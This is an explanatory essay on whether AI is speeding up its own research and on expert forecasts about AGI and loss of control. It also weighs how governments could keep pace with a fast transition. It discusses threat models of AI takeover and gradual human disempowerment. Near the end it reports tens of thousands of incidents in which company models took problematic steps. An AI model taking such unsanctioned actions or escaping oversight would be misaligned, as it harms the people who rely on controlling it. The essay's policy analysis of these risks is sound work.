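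A large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in how fast models improve. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the same work takes 65% as long, so the researcher gets 1.54 times as much done. Under Greenblatt's formula, with no extra compute, software then improves 1.27 times as fast. If software accounts for half of the growth in capabilities, models improve only 1.13 times as fast, a difference that would take very good data to detect.

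### The remaining tasks

But AI is also getting better at the other 60% of the job. If the same eightfold speedup applied to 90% of a researcher's time, output would be 4.7 times the original level instead of 1.54 times. At 100%, it would be eight times. Most of the benefit comes from speeding up the last tasks, so small early gains do not show that later gains will be small.

There is some evidence that AI is reaching those tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' work by stage of a research project and found that use grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Fewer people now attend the office hours that several teams set up for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them. At Anthropic, success on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points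 in six months, to 76% in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

AI's role in deciding what to do next seems to be changing more slowly. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people there set priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

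The reply is also weaker for experiments than for labour, because experiments still need chips. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR expects researchers to work around the chip shortage or Anthropic to buy more chips.

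### A loop, a single jump or more money

A doubled pace could have at least three explanations, with very different consequences. AI may be improving itself in a self-sustaining loop. A single change, such as a new training method or an unusually large model, may have given progress a one-time boost. Or the company may be spending more.

Single changes have sped up AI progress before. Epoch AI compared straight and curved trends on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and it could raise the pace without any loop. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers a fluke and a one-off increase in compute as other explanations for a recent jump.

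Totals across companies can also mislead. Todd notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Growth accelerated largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. The revenue also matters for research because it pays for chips.

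The three explanations predict different things.

| | Self-sustaining loop | Single jump | Heavier spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress with chips and staff held fixed | Keeps rising | Rises once, then levels off or falls back | Falls as ideas get harder to find |
| Time needed for each equal gain | Keeps shrinking | Shrinks once | Shrinks only while budgets grow faster |
| Differences between companies | Largest gains where internal models are best | Gains spread as rivals copy the change | Gains follow budgets |

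The measurement in the first row would be the most informative, but no company is likely to freeze its budget to obtain it. Researchers can approximate it by subtracting the estimated effect of extra chips and staff, as Tadepalli does. This requires good figures for research compute, which differs from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation.

Identifying a feedback loop also takes more than one doubling of the pace. On METR's figures, AI contributes 0.72 of a total pace of 1.9, or about 38%. If that share stayed constant, progress would remain fast but not accelerate. The share falls to about 21% if AI's part of the acceleration is cut to 44% of its size, as in the calculation from Greenblatt's formula. That is close to Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. A loop that needs no outside push must contribute the whole pace, which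 corresponds to the threshold of r = 1 once research is fully automated. AI's share could rise quickly if it takes over the remaining tasks, so the next few internal models should be more informative than the last few.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours because the tests contain too few tasks that long. An acceleration could therefore begin in earnest just as the usual tests become unable to detect it.

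AI companies have some of the missing data. METR saw evidence at Anthropic that it could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this information to tell whether progress comes from a self-improvement loop or a larger budget. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

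## What forecasters and markets expect

The measurements from AI companies cover a few years and a small number of models, so forecasts for the next decade still depend heavily on judgment. Several organizations collect these judgments systematically. Most of their questions are about how capable AI will become, fewer are about economic growth, and very few are about whether people will stay in control. Readers can therefore easily mistake a forecast of capable AI for a forecast of an unmanageable transition.

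### When AI will match people

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of reaching that point by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

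AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. This date should therefore be close to the 2047 date for tasks, but it is 69 years later, so at least one of the two must be badly wrong.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey counted an AI system as AGI if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional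 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, since they give an 80% chance that it comes at all and half of that chance falls by 2050. On the same figures, the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. It is not quite clear which event the experts were dating, because a footnote also describes a higher bar, under which AI must outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

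LEAP asks people to predict the panel's later opinion, which has caused confusion before. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose a "rapid" AI scenario as the closest match to reality, but an early report appeared to say that experts gave that scenario a 23% chance by 2030. Someone could be sure that 23% of panelists would choose the scenario and still think it had almost no chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the problem.

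Few studies ask directly about an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. But the team invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so the proportion cannot be generalised to the whole field.

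### Explosive growth

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal without much effect on growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 ordinary people between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

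The respondents also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts predicted substantial but not unprecedented economic changes in this scenario. Doubts about AI's abilities therefore cannot fully explain their low growth forecasts. They expect something else to hold growth back even if AI is very capable, as the weak-links models predict.

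LEAP's experts sound more dramatic when they rate AI on a ten-level scale of technological importance. In spring 2026 they gave AI a 24% chance of reaching the level of agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching the level of the rise of humans. But the scale measures importance, not speed, and farming took thousands of years to change almost everything about human life.

### Losing control

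In the 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question set no deadline. It combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers do not show how likely respondents thought it was that people would survive but no longer be in charge.

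The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the event began. The audience had chosen to come, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

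Other surveys cover the damage AI might cause. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 5% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates don't measure the chance of losing control of AI, because a terrorist could cause such a catastrophe with AI that remained fully under human control, and people could permanently lose control without anyone dying.

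*Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) reports that 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 types of AI risk. The study used a much looser definition of catastrophe, which a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to meet, so this is not evidence that the experts expect a loss of control.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had defended Kremer's growth model against Garfinkel, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, also favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though someone could favour this while thinking disaster unlikely.

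### How a scenario forecast works

Surveys give dates and percentages but seldom explain how one event would lead to the next, which scenarios try to do. The best known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent, or much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues had not found a good scenario that followed events all the way through.

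They wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same beginning.

A detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance. The authors thought 2027, the year in the title, was the single most likely year, but most of them thought the events would probably come later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, another of the authors, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

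These dates have since changed several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

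A simplified version of their method shows why the dates move so easily. In May 2026 the best model on METR's tests could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours. Suppose coding is fully automated once AI can handle tasks that take a person three working years, or 6,000 hours, and task length doubles every 5.5 months. Reaching that point would take almost 11 doublings, or until spring 2031. If one working year is enough and the doubling time is four months, the date moves up about two years, to mid-2029. Kokotajlo made both changes in April 2026, the first because a new model had impressed him.

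Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after a year and a half, which means programmers work five times as fast as they would without AI.

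The forecasts moved earlier again in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, an even chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

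But progress on most things outsiders can check has been slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. The two findings are compatible, because benchmarks could be behind schedule while AI's contribution to research is ahead. But the finding about research is much less certain. At the low end of METR's range, an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.23.

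### Two forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's achievements in mathematics were a major reason. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He argues that AI has reached or passed human level where a computer can check its work, as in mathematics, and that much of AI research can be checked this way too. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open problems it solves. AI that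 was good only at this kind of research could then compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would be good at many other things.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is finding measures that a system cannot game. Patel answered that the main breakthroughs so far have been general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for text and images of all kinds. He also cited a study, done with a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the recent progress in initial training than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

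The analogy with mathematics is weaker where research needs experiments. Mathematicians want correct proofs, which a computer can check easily. In AI research, a good score in a small training run only suggests how a large model will behave, and testing the large model takes chips and time. Patel's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that AI will produce good research ideas than to the claim that a company could test them fast enough for an intelligence explosion.

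Ege Erdil, who co-authored the r + d condition for explosive growth, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on ideas, and that benchmarks leave out much of what a job requires. He has nonetheless put the odds of runaway growth this century at about even.

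His two numbers imply that the next two years are unusually dangerous. If full automation would soon follow an explosion, even this more cautious forecast gives an explosion a 20% chance by 2029, or roughly 10% a year. Going from 20% to 50% by 2040 takes only about 4% a year. This drop would make sense if present methods either work soon or run into obstacles that take a long time to remove.

### What interest rates imply

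Forecasters lose little by being wrong, but investors can lose a lot of money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. If either belief were common, people would save less and borrow more, and real rates would rise. In a standard model,

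r = ρ + m + θg,

where this r is the real interest rate, unrelated to the returns to research. Impatience is ρ, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, m is zero, θ is 1 and g is 1.5%, the rate is 2%. If people were sure of 30% growth, it would be 30.5%.

Nobody is sure of that, and a chance of it has a much smaller effect than certainty would. Suppose there is a probability q that, when a bond matures, its owner will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. This reduces the bond's price to 1 − q times its usual level. The table shows how many percentage points that adds to its yearly yield.

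| Chance of extinction or vast wealth before the bond matures | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

In late 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2% over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty, which are ordinary rates. Investors were clearly not acting on a belief that vast wealth or extinction was as likely as not within ten years. But these yields don't rule out that investors saw a 5% chance, because government deficits or central bank policy could easily move yields by half a point.

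There are several reasons to doubt even the stronger conclusion. Investors may be wrong, and the few who expect an explosion have little reason to correct the price. They could bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still worth having. People may also save more, which pushes rates down, because they fear losing their jobs to AI or think that owning shares in AI companies will decide who is rich afterwards. If most of the gains go to a small group, everyone else has no reason to expect the higher consumption that the equation requires.

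Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields tended to fall. In the standard model, this would mean that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. No version of the test would show whether investors expected a loss of control that left people alive and no richer.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

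Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving 5, and earlier models had together already solved 3.

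LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the forecast as a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. One early success does not prove that 60% was too low, but together with the programming result it suggests that the panel's dates for AI capabilities are too late.

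Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Those who already expected fast progress made more accurate predictions.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
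| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most respondents had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or its organizers' posts on X. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their success at forecasting benchmark results only weakly supports those larger views. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the year's results no better than those who expected them later.

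Forecasting platforms, where large numbers of people predict or bet on events, have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which predicted chances generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The questions ran from a few hours to a few years, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050. People also have little financial reason to bet on human extinction, because they couldn't collect if they were right.

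Politics has been harder to predict than technology, and whether a fast transition becomes unmanageable depends largely on how governments, companies and voters respond. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that most of the technical predictions in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote before *AI 2027* had held up, while most of the political and cultural ones had not.

AI may soon forecast better than people, at least on some questions. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialized AI systems already equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as what would happen to AI development if a government ordered a pause.

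## When a fast transition becomes unmanageable

People can manage a fast technological change if they respond even faster, but they can fail to manage a slow one if nobody notices it or nobody can undo it.

### What managing a change requires

To manage a technological change, people must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision, all before the harm becomes permanent. A rough condition is

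time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the change is irreversible.

Faster technology usually shrinks the right-hand side, and better institutions shrink the left-hand side. Making a change easier to reverse, for example by keeping the old system working alongside the new one, enlarges the right-hand side and gives slow institutions more time. If one of the steps never happens, the left-hand side is infinite and the pace of the technology makes no difference.

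Response times vary enormously, as two recent cases show.

| | EU AI Act | First COVID-19 vaccine in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Proposal in April 2021 | Virus genome published in January 2020 |
| Decision | Final law published in July 2024 | Authorization on 11 December 2020 |
| Action | In stages until 2028 | Vaccinations from 14 December 2020 |
| Reversal | Needs a new law, as in 2026 | Regulator can revoke the authorization |

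The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will take full effect in 2028, seven years after it was proposed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for many high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than planned, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. But the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI started on time. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about thirteenfold during the extension.

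The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months. The companies announced successful trial results on 9 November 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine a month later. Some of that month may have been spent on procedure alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that the FDA must announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days ahead.

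The vaccine had advantages that a law on AI lacks. Scientists had studied coronaviruses and this type of vaccine for years, the FDA already had the power to authorize drugs in an emergency, and a trial could show whether the vaccine worked. The AI Act has to cover thousands of products, including some that don't exist yet, and no trial can show whether it is a good law. The vaccine therefore shows how fast a government can act when the threat is obvious, the remedy is testable and the legal power already exists. In an AI emergency, the threat might be obvious, but the government might have neither a testable remedy nor the legal power to act.

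### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to act both early and well. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The AI Act ran into the first half of this dilemma. The 2021 proposal classified AI by the risk of each use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added that chapter during the negotiations. In this case slowness improved the law, because a version finished within a year would have left out the kind of AI that has since mattered most.

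Social effects are especially hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not materialize.

The second half of the dilemma depends on how quickly people come to rely on AI. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. A law firm that uses a chatbot can still stop, so use does not imply dependence. But if dependence grows almost as quickly as use, then once people know the harms, they may have less time to change course easily than it takes to pass a law.

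Collingridge advised people to put less effort into prediction and more into keeping technologies easy to change. How easy an AI model is to change depends on how a company releases it. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one after people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that define it.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of the century after 1925 arrive within ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War takes about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide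 within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen, only sooner. The danger arises when technology speeds up more than people and institutions do. People's thinking and conversations are hard to speed up, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

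Uneven acceleration also creates a backlog. Suppose technology raises one major question a year and a legislature takes a year to settle each one. If technology moves ten times as fast and the legislature doesn't speed up, 100 questions arrive in a decade and 90 are still unsettled at the end. The legislature would fall behind even if it could have handled any one of those questions well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advanced AI will probably accelerate progress this much, because the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. They claim only that people would find it harder to make good decisions in time, not that the accelerated decade would be worse than ordinary progress.

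The comparison with the 20th century may overstate how quickly society would change. That century's inventions changed the world only after people had built factories, trained workers and found customers. Extra research would not make all of that ten times faster, even if it produced a century's worth of inventions in a decade.

A mild version of this mismatch occurred in 2026, when the EU gave companies more time to comply with its AI Act while progress at Anthropic sped up. But the delay is weak evidence that the EU could not keep up. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the delay spoke of simplification and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and "only bought (itself) more time". A faster EU with the same priorities might have made the same choice.

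### Losing control without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves gradually and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people for long without failing. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, these systems no longer need people. People also become less able to steer them, because people without wages have less to spend and a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to listen to them. Soldiers and police officers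 can refuse an order, but machines that replace them might not.

Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would no longer need an employer, but they would rely for income on a government that no longer depended on them.

Efforts to manage the change could fail at several steps. People might not notice the problem, because output and living standards could rise throughout. If they did notice, they might put off a decision for as long as AI kept bringing in money. By the time they acted, strikes and tax revolts might no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

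The argument's closest real example is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar income and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This example supports the proposed mechanism, but Norway suggests a limit. It grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Established democracies may therefore be safer than the argument implies, although Norway's government still needs its citizens to work and to serve in the army.

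In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes feedback that makes matters worse but omits feedback that would slow things down. People who expect to lose their work or status can organize and fight back. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sharp break in society before such AI exists.

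This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control gradually and without objection. It is a weaker reason to expect them to stay in control, because a serious conflict could also push each side to hand more decisions to AI. Resistance also has to come early, while companies and governments still need the people resisting.

Employment figures so far show little of the displacement that the argument depends on. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable. But the argument is about what happens after AI has replaced most workers, so healthy job figures now are weak evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI spends without supervision.

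In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) also thinks an explosion may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety, since steady progress already poses the problem. Even sceptics of an explosion accept that progress is fast. Smith cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who consider an explosion unlikely but find that AI progress has accelerated, at a rising cost per unit of progress.

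A simple calculation shows where Smith's point holds. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some new way once it can do tasks eight times as long as today's. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would reach that point in 13 months, or in six and a half at twice the pace. The EU needed 39 months to agree on the AI Act, and a response that slow would be too late in either case. A government that could respond in 11 months, as the US did with the vaccine, would be in time at the slower pace but not at the faster one.

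The acceleration therefore makes no difference to slow institutions, but it could leave fast ones unable to keep up. In an intelligence explosion, the time available to respond would also keep shrinking, so an agency quick enough for one problem could be too slow for the next. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that 22 authors who modelled such an explosion in September 2026 warn that "the window for action may close" once it begins.

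### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have much more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is unimportant.

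Self-driving cars face such a limit. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to test some systems in the real world to find out how they fail. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

If AI does its harm when people deploy it, then the time on the right-hand side of the condition should be measured from deployment, not invention. Every product launch, purchase and reorganization also gives someone a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should worry less about how fast AI's abilities improve and pay more attention to how people use them. They think this would be true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

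The economy in 2026 mostly fits this view. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to average GDP growth and American unemployment below 5%. Furman's estimates from November also fit it, although AI had by then solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that adoption is slow. Besides the figures for lawyers, it cites a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code. These numbers are compatible with small economic effects. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a paragraph counts as a user, but courts and law firms may take much longer to reorganize their work around AI. Fast adoption by individuals can still cause harm that no organization has approved, as it has with AI companions.

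Slow adoption gives little protection against people who want to do harm, because an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, but they oppose responses such as banning the release of dangerous models, partly because rivals could match the leading models within months. They prefer resilience, which means building many separate defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic.

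But resilience requires governments to prepare in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for making drastic measures look attractive. Their argument about misuse depends less on slow adoption than on whether slow institutions can improve, which is the point in dispute.

AI companies are another exception. They can use a new model in their own research, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, without launching a product, finding customers or waiting for regulatory approval.

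Writing in September 2026, Narayanan expects that even if AI can do every task someone can write down, people will keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that fully closed-loop AI self-improvement could remove it. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely.

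This concession matters because it makes the safeguard depend on a choice. Courts and hospitals adopt AI slowly whether or not anyone plans it, but an AI company keeps people in its research loop only while they are useful, or while the company or a government insists on it.

Events inside the companies in 2026 are mixed evidence of control. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The companies noticed the incidents, and they can act within days, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training. But understanding so many incidents takes a long time, and outsiders can respond only to what they hear about.

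### Speeding up the response

AI could also make institutions faster. It can look for warning signs in large amounts of data, summarize evidence and draft rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting to build such tools now and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using them. They still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit how fast people can make good decisions.

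How much AI could speed up lawmaking depends on how much of the process it can do faster. Suppose half of the 39 months that the EU spent on the AI Act went into analysis and drafting, and AI did that half ten times faster. The law would have taken about 21 months. If technology were also moving ten times as fast, those 21 months would bring as much progress as almost 18 years at the old pace.

The other half is consultation, negotiation and voting, which are slow partly because many people have a say. A government could hand these to AI as well. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems could put new regulations into effect almost instantly, but that officials might need still more AI to understand the decisions they wanted to review. The government would then keep pace with the technology, but voters and even ministers would lose control of the government.

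A safer way to save time is to make some decisions in advance. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, so officials don't have to choose a threshold during a crisis. The FDA's emergency powers saved time in 2020 because they already existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, such as those to share power after AI surpasses people, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion.

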